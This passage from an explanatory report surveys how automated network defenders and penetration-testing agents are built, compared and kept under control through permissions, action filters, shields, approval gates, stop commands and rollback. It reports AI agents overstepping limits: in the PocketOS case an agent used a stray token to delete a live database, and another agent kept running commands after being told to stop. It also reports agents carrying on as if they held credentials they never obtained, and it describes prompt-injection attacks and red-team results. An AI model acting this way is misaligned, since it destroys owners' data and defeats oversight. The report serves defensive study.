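Some of its failures suggest how it might fail against an unfamiliar attacker. Against the Enticed attacker, it sometimes used both of its decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to another machine. Against the Avoidant attacker, it sometimes switched back and forth between isolating and rebooting a machine while it was unsure which attacker it faced, interrupting users for no benefit. An unfamiliar attacker could prolong that uncertainty.

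### Language models and unfamiliar problems

An LLM-planned controller can accept a text description of a new network without further training. It is harder to tell whether the model reasons about that particular network or repeats advice that usually works.

*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) tested this with seven attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take towards a target. The scenarios included ransomware, stolen payment cards and an attack on industrial equipment. Four language models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) had to choose a whole set of protective measures at once, within a budget, so the experiment tests planning rather than moment-to-moment defence.

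The risk of a plan is the attacker's chance of success along the best remaining route:

R = max over all routes of (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

where each p is the chance of completing one step. Suppose that an office has two routes to its file server, both certain to succeed if nobody protects them, and can afford two measures. Two strong measures on route A each cut the attacker's chance to a tenth, and one weak measure on route B cuts it to half. Buying both strong measures leaves route B open, so the risk is still 1. Buying one strong and one weak measure lowers it to 0.5. A "greedy" rule that always picks the strongest measures makes the wrong choice because it ignores the routes.

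Four language models rated the anonymous plans from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). The mathematically optimal plans averaged 4.82, and the plans from the language models averaged between 4.29 and 4.63. A rule that protected as many steps as possible got 3.91, the greedy rule got 3.55, and deliberately poor plans got 1.76. The ratings broadly match the calculated risks. The language models' plans came close to the optimum on the four simplest problems but fell clearly short on the larger ones.

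Much of the fragility was in how the plans were rated. Lower risk should bring a higher rating, and on the smallest graph the correlation between ratings and calculated risk was strong, at −0.87. On the largest graph, which had 30 points and 44 routes, it was only −0.27. Claude's plans had the lowest risk of any language model's but received the lowest average rating, apparently because they relied on measures that looked weak individually.

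Labels also affected the judges' ratings. When the researchers called the deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44, and it beat the true optimum in 26% of cases. That share was 71% with a different prompt, which asked for numerical scores and didn't mention reducing risk.

The judges coped well when the researchers replaced the names of the measures with labels like "control_1" but kept the attack graph. When the researchers also removed the graph, the greedy plans rose to first place with a score of 5.42, while the optimal plans scored 4.31. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can tell which routes a plan blocks without knowing the routes, but the judges still gave confident ratings. In one test on the payment-card scenario, with the graph available, they preferred a plan built around a well-known type of encryption, even though the plan didn't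 cover the graph's routes well.

An LLM-planned controller has to judge its own options, so these weaknesses could affect its actions. In the office, a model might choose a popular security measure that doesn't protect the file server, or treat a program as safe because it is described that way.

Malacaria and Zhang also asked the models to write a program that solves this type of problem, then ran the programs on 36 new graphs. Whenever a program finished, its plan was optimal. Claude's and Grok's programs finished on all 36 graphs, while ChatGPT's ran out of time on one and Gemini's on seven. A model that plans unreliably in text can therefore describe an unfamiliar problem well enough for ordinary software to solve it, given the necessary numbers.

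Planning tests outside security show a similar dependence on familiar wording, though it has weakened. In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati gave OpenAI's o1-preview problems about stacking blocks. It solved 97.8% of them in ordinary language but only 52.8% when misleading words replaced the names of the actions and objects. Both versions had the same logic, so they would have been equally easy for a classical planner.

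In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp ran a similar test on a wider range of harder problems. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Disguising the words still lowered its score, but by less than in earlier models. GPT-5 is no longer among the best models, so current ones can probably do better.

These problems specify every action and its effects, whereas Anthropic's Project Vend was closer to a task nobody had fully described. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold goods below cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Newer models did much better in a second phase, helped by better tools and fixed procedures such as checking prices before making an offer. They still nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a price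 fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

There is less evidence about how language models cope with an opponent who changes behaviour, and the GPT-4o-mini experiment in CAGE 4 is a poor guide to current models. A fair test would change the opponent's behaviour partway through and measure how long a model takes to respond.

### People, practice and lost skill

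People can sometimes handle an emergency that no procedure covers. In 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without their normal flight controls. The crew and an off-duty instructor steered by changing the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft crashed on the runway at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Other pilots later attempted the landing in a simulator, and investigators concluded that it was too unpredictable to teach.

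The case shows what people can do but not how often they succeed. Experience also mattered, because the instructor had practised flying this way in a simulator after a similar accident killed 520 people in Japan.

Like language models, people depend on what they already know. In a 2018 study, *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play an unfamiliar game. Players finished the original version in about two minutes, because a ladder looked like something to climb and spikes looked dangerous. When the researchers removed these visual clues but kept the same rules, finishing could take more than 20 minutes. An administrator who knows ordinary office networks may be similarly slow on a factory's control system.

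People can also lose the skills they need for unusual cases if automation does the routine work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong, but by then the operator has had little practice.

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* found signs that experienced doctors in Poland lost some skill after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain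 part of the fall. They also compared periods of only three months, and a skill is unlikely to fade much in so short a time.

Some skills fade more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation flew did better at these tasks.

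An administrator whose controller handles every routine alert could have the same trouble. They might still know the command that isolates PC-7 but struggle to work out whether NightSave is malware. Investigating a few alerts each week before seeing the controller's answer would keep that skill in use and give the office an early sign if the controller no longer fits its network.

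## How can each controller be kept within limits and stopped?

All four kinds of controller make mistakes, so an agent's owner needs limits that still hold when the controller chooses badly. The owner can shorten the list of possible actions, restrict permissions, filter each action, require a person's approval, provide a stop command, and make actions reversible. An accident in April 2026 shows why writing the limits into the agent's instructions isn't enough.

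### Instructions in a prompt

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The company was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume.

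To do so, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway, the company's hosting provider, a single request that deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

When Crane asked about the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only the staging copy would be affected. It also quoted a rule in its instructions that forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but Crane confirms that the company had set rules like this one. Crane concludes that system prompts are advisory and do not enforce the rules they contain.

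The rule the agent quoted was about commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so the model had to infer that it also applied to databases. Even a perfectly worded rule is text that the model reads alongside the task, the tool results and its own plan, and nothing guarantees that the model will give the rule enough weight. By contrast, the hosting provider's server checks permissions after the model has chosen an action, so the model's reasoning doesn't affect the result of the check.

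Instructions are an even weaker limit when an opponent writes some of the text an agent reads. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into that text, and the model may follow them instead of its owner's. Penetration-testing agents are especially exposed because they constantly read web pages, files and error messages from systems that may be hostile.

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) argues that guardrails made for chat don't suit penetration testing agents. Those guardrails are designed for single question-and-answer exchanges supervised by a person, with trustworthy input and text-only output. A testing agent may work through many steps without supervision, read input that an adversary controls, and turn the model's output directly into commands. A guardrail that looks for harmful text also can't determine whether a break-in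 is authorised, because the same command can be legitimate or criminal depending on the address it targets.

Some current models resist prompt injection well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, where an automatic classifier checks the agent's actions. Without that check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with its own automatic review and 19.03% without it, though OpenAI has since updated the review.

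But 72 scenarios can't rule out a small failure rate. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the upper limit on that rate is about 4% by the 3/n rule. A real attacker can also keep trying new attacks. An agent's owner should therefore assume that an injection may succeed, and limit what the agent could do afterwards.

### Fewer actions and narrower permissions

The simplest limit is to leave dangerous actions off the controller's list. The office's controller can only watch, isolate, reboot or do nothing, so it can't choose to delete the payroll files. This works only if each action does just what its designers intended and the agent has no other way to act. This limit suits rule-based and learned controllers, which usually have a fixed list of actions, but designers often give LLM-planned controllers a general command line, which can do almost anything.

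Specific tools also make it easier to write precise limits. *Tether* (2026) compares two versions of a rule against uploading a copy of a particular file. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can block the upload unless the agent has rewritten the copy. If the agent has only a command line, each action arrives as a line of text, and the rule can only approximate that check.

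Permissions limit what a controller can reach with the actions available to it. The operating system, a firewall or an online service checks each request and refuses any that the controller's account isn't allowed to make. This works for every kind of controller, including people. Consultants who accidentally shut down a gas utility might not have reached its pipeline controls if a firewall had blocked them.

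For a penetration test, the office could use a firewall that lets the agent's machine connect only to authorised addresses. The agent then can't contact anything else directly unless it can change the firewall. But if it breaks into an authorised server, it may be able to connect to other machines from there, so the firewall also has to restrict traffic leaving that server.

A narrower token would probably have prevented the PocketOS accident. Crane says that Railway didn't offer one. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. These options mostly restrict where a token works. Crane also needed to restrict what it could do, because managing web addresses doesn't require permission to delete storage,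 even in the right project.

The main drawback of tight permissions is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from the rest of the system, as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. People may then grant broad permissions to save time. Others grant them without realising it, as Crane did.

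### Action filters

Permission to use a tool often covers harmful uses as well as harmless ones. An action filter checks each proposed action before it runs. Suppose the office has authorised a test of its file server (192.0.2.10) and its web server (192.0.2.11). The office forbids the tester from changing data, stopping a service, or sending client data elsewhere.

Let A be the set of authorised addresses and F the set of forbidden effects. For a proposed action a, let T(a) be every address it touches and E(a) every effect it could have. The filter allows the action only if

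T(a) ⊆ A and E(a) ∩ F = ∅

The filter allows an action only if every address is on the authorised list and none of the action's effects are on the forbidden list. It also blocks any action with unknown effects.

| Proposed action | Addresses | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the services on the file server | 192.0.2.10 | Reads information | Allowed |
| List the services on a newly found printer | 192.0.2.40 | Reads information | Blocked because of the address |
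| Restart the web server | 192.0.2.11 | Stops a service | Blocked because of the effect |
| Copy client files to an outside machine | 192.0.2.10 and 198.51.100.7 | Sends client data elsewhere | Blocked for both reasons |
| Run an unfamiliar script on the web server | 192.0.2.11 | Unknown | Blocked because the effect is unknown |

The filter blocks every action it recognises as forbidden, as long as every action passes through it and the agent can't edit its lists. It has to determine the addresses itself, because the agent's description may be wrong. If the agent asks to connect to "fileserver", the filter should look up the address and make sure the connection goes to that exact address, since the name could point to a different machine a moment later.

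The list of effects is harder to get right. In Duggan's report, a ping sweep set a robotic arm moving, yet most filters would probably classify the sweep as "reads information". Somebody who knows the equipment has to decide which actions are harmless on it.

Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. In a penetration test, an agent may need to read a client file and upload a report, but the report shouldn't contain the file. *MENTOR* (2026) compares filters for LLM agents by several features, including whether they check the order of actions and the values in each request. Some filters also track unfinished duties and don't let the agent end its task until it has completed them. One such duty could be to delete any accounts the agent created during the test.

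When people can't list an action's effects beforehand, a filter may be able to predict them. *SiLR* (2026) describes a filter that simulates each action an LLM proposes before letting it run, on the assumption that an attacker may already control the model. The filter compares safety violations in each part of the system separately, so an improvement in one part can't hide damage in another. If the simulation is inaccurate, the filter may let harmful actions through.

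A trained classifier can also judge each action, as in Claude Code's auto mode. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's work, an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website, and the classifier blocked it. A list of authorised addresses could also have caught this, but a classifier can judge cases that nobody thought to list. However, in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Fixed rules are better for limits that somebody can state exactly, such as which addresses are authorised.

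*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that filtering an LLM agent's actions with fixed checks could raise its task success as well as its safety, because some of the blocked actions would have corrupted data and made the task impossible to finish. The filter should also return a clear error when it blocks an action. In CAGE 4, the simulator silently discarded orders, and some defenders kept repeating them.

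Filters suit LLM-planned controllers best, because these controllers can propose actions that nobody anticipated. Filters also help with learned controllers and with people, who make mistakes such as mistyping an address. A simple rule-based controller may not need a filter if somebody has already checked all its possible actions.

### Runtime assurance

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls a state safe only if the system can still avoid breaking a rule from there. Its example of an unsafe state is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't broken the rule against hitting the wall yet, but nothing can now prevent the crash.

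For a car heading straight for a wall at speed v, with maximum braking b, the distance to the wall must be at least

d = v² / 2b

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a monitor checks the car ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the brakes must come on whenever a check finds the car less than 27 metres from where it must stop.

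In runtime assurance, a complex controller, such as a neural network or a person, runs the system while a monitor checks for this kind of boundary. A simple backup controller takes over just before the system would cross it. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

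The main advantage is that engineers only need to verify the monitor and the backup. If the proof is sound, the system stays safe whatever the complex controller requests, and engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model used in the proof, for example because the road is icy and the brakes are weaker than expected.

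*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers don't always have to verify the backup controller in advance either, because checks while the system runs can replace that verification. In one case study, the checks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

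The backup also needs a safe state to aim for. A car can stop, and an aeroplane can circle. In the train examples in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the backup brakes as hard as it can. A safe state is harder to find in a computer network. A penetration tester can usually stop sending traffic, but if a defender stops while an intruder is spreading, the intruder may reach the file server. The office's backup might keep suspicious machines isolated and leave everything else running, though nobody could prove that this is always safe without a good model of the intruder.

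### Shields for learned policies

A shield applies the same idea to a learned policy. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines it as a mechanism that watches a policy's actions and overrides them only when they would otherwise lead to a violation. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

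Here P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and m(s′) is the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state from s′ if all later choices are the safest possible. The sum covers every state the action could lead to.

Suppose the unsafe state is an intruder on the office's file server. After an alert on PC-7, doing nothing has a 10% chance of letting an intruder spread, in which case even the best defence fails 40% of the time. Otherwise, the remaining risk is 1%. The risk of doing nothing is then

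0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.049

If isolating PC-7 has a risk of 0.005 and the office sets a risk threshold of 0.02, the shield rules out doing nothing. A pre-shield removes that option before the policy chooses, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield allows only the least risky one.

The threshold applies to each decision, so the total risk across many decisions can be much higher. A policy that takes an independent 1% risk 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one failure. Only a threshold of zero avoids this, and it may leave the policy with very few options.

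Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal reasonably often but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. With a shield, it scored well much earlier and slipped in only a few times. In another, the agent had to avoid an opponent, and it learned to do so reliably only with a shield.

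The shield needs a model of the environment, which took little effort here because the researchers' software generates one for each grid world. Their current method also works only when there are few possible states, which excludes most real networks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds the model from the agent's own experience. But to gain that experience, the agent has to try unfamiliar actions, some of which may be unsafe.

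### Approval gates

An approval gate guarantees that an action won't run until somebody permits it, provided that the agent can't bypass the gate. The person may still approve the action without understanding it or even reading the request. Gates suit slow controllers whose actions a person can judge, so they are a poor fit for a learned controller that makes a hundred decisions a second.

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%).

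Testers also got worse at reviewing commands as the requests added up, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

Testers added almost nothing to the classifier in this experiment. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers caught only 6 that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). Both missed the other 110, so a second check doesn't help much if it misses the same cases as the first.

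The experiment probably exaggerates how bad people are at this. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a company's own staff. Anthropic was about to make the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier wrongly blocked. But the difference is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

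Over-trust differs from fatigue in that even an alert person may approve something because the machine is usually right. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a mostly reliable computer aid. People with the aid missed problems that it didn't point out. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and their other instruments, which were always correct.

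Approval becomes even harder with many agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) points out that companies may soon use thousands of agents. If a thousand agents each ask for approval 20 times a day, and each request takes ten seconds to read, reviewing one day's requests takes about 56 hours, which is a full day's work for seven people.

Defenders of human approval reply that fewer, better-chosen gates would work better. Some of Anthropic's figures support them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual commands, so they clearly read some requests. However, they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. Having fewer gates also can't be enough alone, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

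An approval request has to make the danger clear. A reviewer learns very little from "Delete volume 3d2c42fb" but would find it hard to approve "permanently delete the live customer database" by accident. Crane suggests making the person type the volume's name or confirm by text message, so that the agent can't complete the step itself. Abdelwahab describes how Railway's users can collect changes and review them together before any take effect. Anthropic made automatic checks the default but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

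### Stop commands

A stop command should guarantee that the agent takes no further actions. Perhaps the largest failure to stop an automated system in time happened in 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The system followed fixed rules and used no AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

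Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code used the same signal that had once switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares and never retested the function.

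When the market opened on August 1, the server began sending orders continuously. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop the program. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw huge positions building up in one account. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the program, so its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers fail in the same way.

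An automatic limit would have helped most. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had built up at a steady rate, Knight would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too quickly for a person to react. The SEC also mentions a simpler check, comparing the orders leaving the program with those that entered it.

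Fast controllers, whether rule-based or learned, need an automatic stop that triggers when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, the office could halt its defender if the defender isolates more than three machines in ten minutes. But an automatic stop can trigger at the wrong moment, and an intruder who knew about this one might set off false alerts to switch the defender off. The stop should therefore alert a person and leave the backup controller running.

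An LLM-planned controller needs a stop that works outside the conversation. Crane cites a case in which a Cursor user typed an instruction not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged it but then ran more commands. A reliable stop ends the program, cancels its access tokens and cuts its network connection. It must also stop any scripts or other agents that the agent has started, because these can keep running after the model has stopped. Access tokens that expire every few minutes provide some protection if nobody can reach the machine.

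There must also be a way to stop human controllers. Before a penetration test, the client and the testers can agree on who may stop the test and on a phone number that somebody will answer.

### Rollback

Rollback restores an earlier state after a bad action. It works for every controller, even when no one predicted the mistake. It requires a good copy of the earlier state, stored where the agent can't reach it, and enough time to notice that something is wrong.

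PocketOS seemed to have neither. Its backups were on the volume the agent deleted, and the most recent other copy it could find was three months old. Railway gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion made on its website, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

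Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours. Abdelwahab's simplified version of the code calculates a deletion time and schedules the deletion for then, and users can cancel until that time. Of the limits here that would have made the PocketOS accident harmless, this is probably the easiest to add. It works even if the token is too broad, the model doesn't follow its instructions and nobody is watching.

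Recovering the data doesn't undo the harm done while it was missing, though. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours, during which rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

Some actions can't be undone. Knight had bought and sold shares, so restoring its computers to their state before the market opened wouldn't have cancelled the trades. An administrator can reconnect PC-7 in seconds if the office's agent isolates it by mistake, but restoring a backup won't retrieve a payroll file the agent has sent to a stranger. For actions like that, the office has to rely on limits that apply before the agent acts.

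## How do the four compare in penetration testing?

The main studies of automated penetration testing each cover only one or two of the four controllers, and each uses its own network. Their success rates can't be used to rank the controllers, because taking over a tenth of one network may be harder than taking over all of another. The studies are more useful for seeing how far each controller gets, where it stops, and what mistakes it makes.

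### Scripted emulation tools

Holm and Helgeson, in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, tested four tools that attack a network without an operator. Their test network had 56 machines in eight segments and no antivirus software. Each tool started with control of one workstation, sometimes with an administrator's rights and sometimes with an ordinary user's, and ran for six hours. The researchers completed 283 tests, which took about 1,700 hours. These are the averages:

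| Tool | Machines discovered | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Lore | 100% | 97% |
| Caldera | 27% | 7% |
| Infection Monkey | 23% | 0% |
| Deep Exploit | 0% | 0% |

Caldera's 7% amounts to about four machines. It ran with 162 actions and a planner that checks which actions are possible but not which are worth doing. Lore has about 6,000 actions and uses trained models to rank the possible ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of having more actions from the effect of choosing better among them.

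Holm and Helgeson work at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which developed Lore, and the test network resembled one from a 2024 defence exercise. They seem to have tried to be fair, since they hadn't trained Lore's models on this network and they repaired faults in Caldera and Deep Exploit before testing them. Still, another team might get worse results with Lore, or better results with Caldera if they knew it well.

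Bounty Hunter, the Caldera add-on that passes rewards backwards from a goal, did much better on a smaller job. In *Bounty Hunter*, Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2026) gave it a range of addresses and the goal of taking over a Windows domain, a group of machines that share one system of accounts. The domain had two workstations and a server that managed the accounts. Bounty Hunter broke into a workstation, collected information about the domain, and searched stored files for an administrator's password. When that search failed, it switched to another method, gained the higher privileges that method needed, and took over the domain. The attack took about 12.5 minutes.

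Bounty Hunter took about 15 seconds to choose each action because it recalculated the value of more than 1,700 actions. That is much slower than the estimated 0.94 seconds for a language model's decision in CAGE 4. The slower speed made little difference here, since running the actions and waiting for the results took more than 80% of the time.

The researchers had made the goal reachable by adding 22 actions based on a known attack campaign, including the ones the goal required, and switching off the antivirus software that would have blocked Caldera's standard programs. Bounty Hunter therefore had to find the right order for suitable actions but didn't have to invent any.

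That may be enough for adversary emulation, where the point is to reproduce known behaviour. Bounty Hunter also lets a trainer choose how noisy the attacker should be. Each action has a detectability score d, and the planner multiplies the action's value by dʷ, where w is a weight the trainer sets. In the researchers' example, two ways of collecting information about the domain are both worth 401, but one has a detectability of 2 and the other 1.27:

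| Weight | Noisier action | Quieter action | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 401 × 2 = 802 | 401 × 1.27 ≈ 509 | Noisier |
| w = −1 | 401 / 2 = 200.5 | 401 / 1.27 ≈ 316 | Quieter |

By default, Bounty Hunter always picks the action with the highest value, so defenders who repeat an exercise can learn what comes next. With random selection switched on, 1,000 runs produced 999 different sequences, averaging 15.6 actions. Raising the reward for the goal tenfold made the attacker more direct, cutting the average to 5.2 actions and the number of different sequences to 628. An auditor can still reproduce a run because the planner can start from a saved random seed.

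### Why learned testers have mostly stayed in simulators

Usable testers trained by reinforcement learning are rare. Holm and Helgeson narrowed 23,257 GitHub projects to five candidates besides Lore. One of them, AutoPentest-DRL, uses reinforcement learning, but they excluded it because its developers offer attacks on real networks only as a demonstration and the user must first prepare data about the target.

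Deep Exploit also contains a neural network, but it is trained by supervised learning, from examples with known answers. The researchers let it practise on the target systems before the tests, and it still found nothing.

As in network defence, the amount of practice a learned agent needs is probably the main obstacle. On a real network, somebody would also have to restore the machines after every successful attack. A simulator makes practice quick but can leave out much of the work, such as adapting an attack to the software's exact version or making sense of an unexpected error message. A fixed list of actions also suits the job poorly, because each break-in may reveal new kinds of machine.

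Lore avoids some of these problems by using written rules to list the possible actions and trained models only to rank them. Developers of language models have instead used reinforcement learning to train models that already read and write text. There is little evidence outside simulators for learned controllers in the strict sense, whose policies are trained from scratch for penetration testing.

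### An expert's plan or only a goal

Language models can attempt a penetration test without task-specific training, but their performance depends heavily on how much of the plan a person gives them. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a laboratory copy of a company's Windows network. The agent started on one machine and had to reach a protected file on another, then remove its traces.

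They compared three arrangements. In one, a human expert supplied an ordered list of tasks and a test for each. In another, the model received the goal and some background facts and wrote its own list. In the third, it received only the goal and what it could observe from its first machine, so it had to explore before it could plan. These are the results for the simpler of two scenarios:

| Model | Expert's plan | Own plan | Goal only |
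|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 tasks, 17 min | 10 of 20, 127 min | 16 of 20, 199 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9, 30 min | 19 of 20, 82 min | 5 of 20, 45 min |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9, 33 min | 6 of 13, 36 min | 2 of 10, 66 min |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9, 28 min | 5 of 9, 44 min | 4 of 11, 32 min |

The other scenario required the agent to move through an intermediate machine, and no model finished it. The best results were 6 of 10 tasks with the expert's plan, 8 of 20 with the model's own plan, and 10 of 20 with only the goal.

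Each result is the best of several runs, so the table doesn't show how often a model succeeds. The task lists also differ. The expert's plan set the same nine tasks throughout, but without it each model wrote its own list, and splitting an easy step into several can raise a model's percentage.

The percentage of tasks completed doesn't always show whether the attack worked. Given only the goal, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 tasks but failed the last one, reaching the protected file. Opus 4.5, following its own plan, never completed the task of obtaining an administrator's credentials, but it read the file by another route.

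Another copy of the same model judged whether each task was complete. The researchers checked these judgments by hand for the runs with an expert's plan, but don't report checking the others. All the models date from late 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

Even so, the expert's plan saved effort. Given only the goal, Sonnet 4.5 took more than 11 times as long and processed nearly 10 times as much text as it did with the plan. Part of the saving came because the expert had already found the route, so the runs with the plan mostly tested whether a model could follow it.

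### Where these agents fail

Runs with the expert's plan also included many failed attempts. In one run, the agent needed four tries to prepare the first machine. In another, it needed nine tries and 11 minutes to start a remote-control program.

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) examines the best runs from the same system in more detail. Five language models read each run's complete log and voted on what had mainly held the agent back. The study includes 29 runs with all five votes.

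In the simpler scenario, agents given an expert's plan mostly had trouble carrying it out, for example by writing faulty commands. When the agents wrote their own plans, the judges blamed planning in all four main models, by at least four votes out of five for each. The most common fault was an unsupported assumption, such as treating a password for one part of the network as valid in another. The agents then tried the same useless password with different tools.

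In the harder scenario, by contrast, agents given an expert's plan struggled with planning and recovery, while those that made their own plans mostly failed at execution. An expert's plan therefore doesn't reliably remove any particular kind of failure.

The judges also looked for meaningful adaptation, which they defined as changing the underlying assumption or strategy, not just rewording a command. In the simpler scenario, they found none in 5 of 20 judgments when the agent had the expert's plan, 15 of 20 when it had its own plan, and all 20 when it had only a goal. In the harder scenario, they found none in all 20 judgments when the agent had an expert's plan. Each set of 20 judgments covers only four runs, because each run received five judgments.

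Bounty Hunter, a classical planner, can't treat a password as available until an action has added it to its list of known facts, whereas a language model can write that it has the password when it doesn't, and carry on. Mamun and colleagues saw language models do this in several runs. One agent spent 29 minutes failing to collect credentials, then continued as if it had succeeded and never reached its goal.

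Language models made the diagnoses from the best runs only, and there were no human labels to check them against. The laboratory also had no active defender. An agent that retries the same idea for half an hour would probably do worse on a network that someone was monitoring.

### Professionals and ARTEMIS on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM-planned agents with people on a network of about 8,000 machines in daily use at a university's computer science department. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active testing.

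The researchers also built an agent called ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among other models, which can investigate several machines at once, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

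Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for the technical skill it required. These are some of the results:

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
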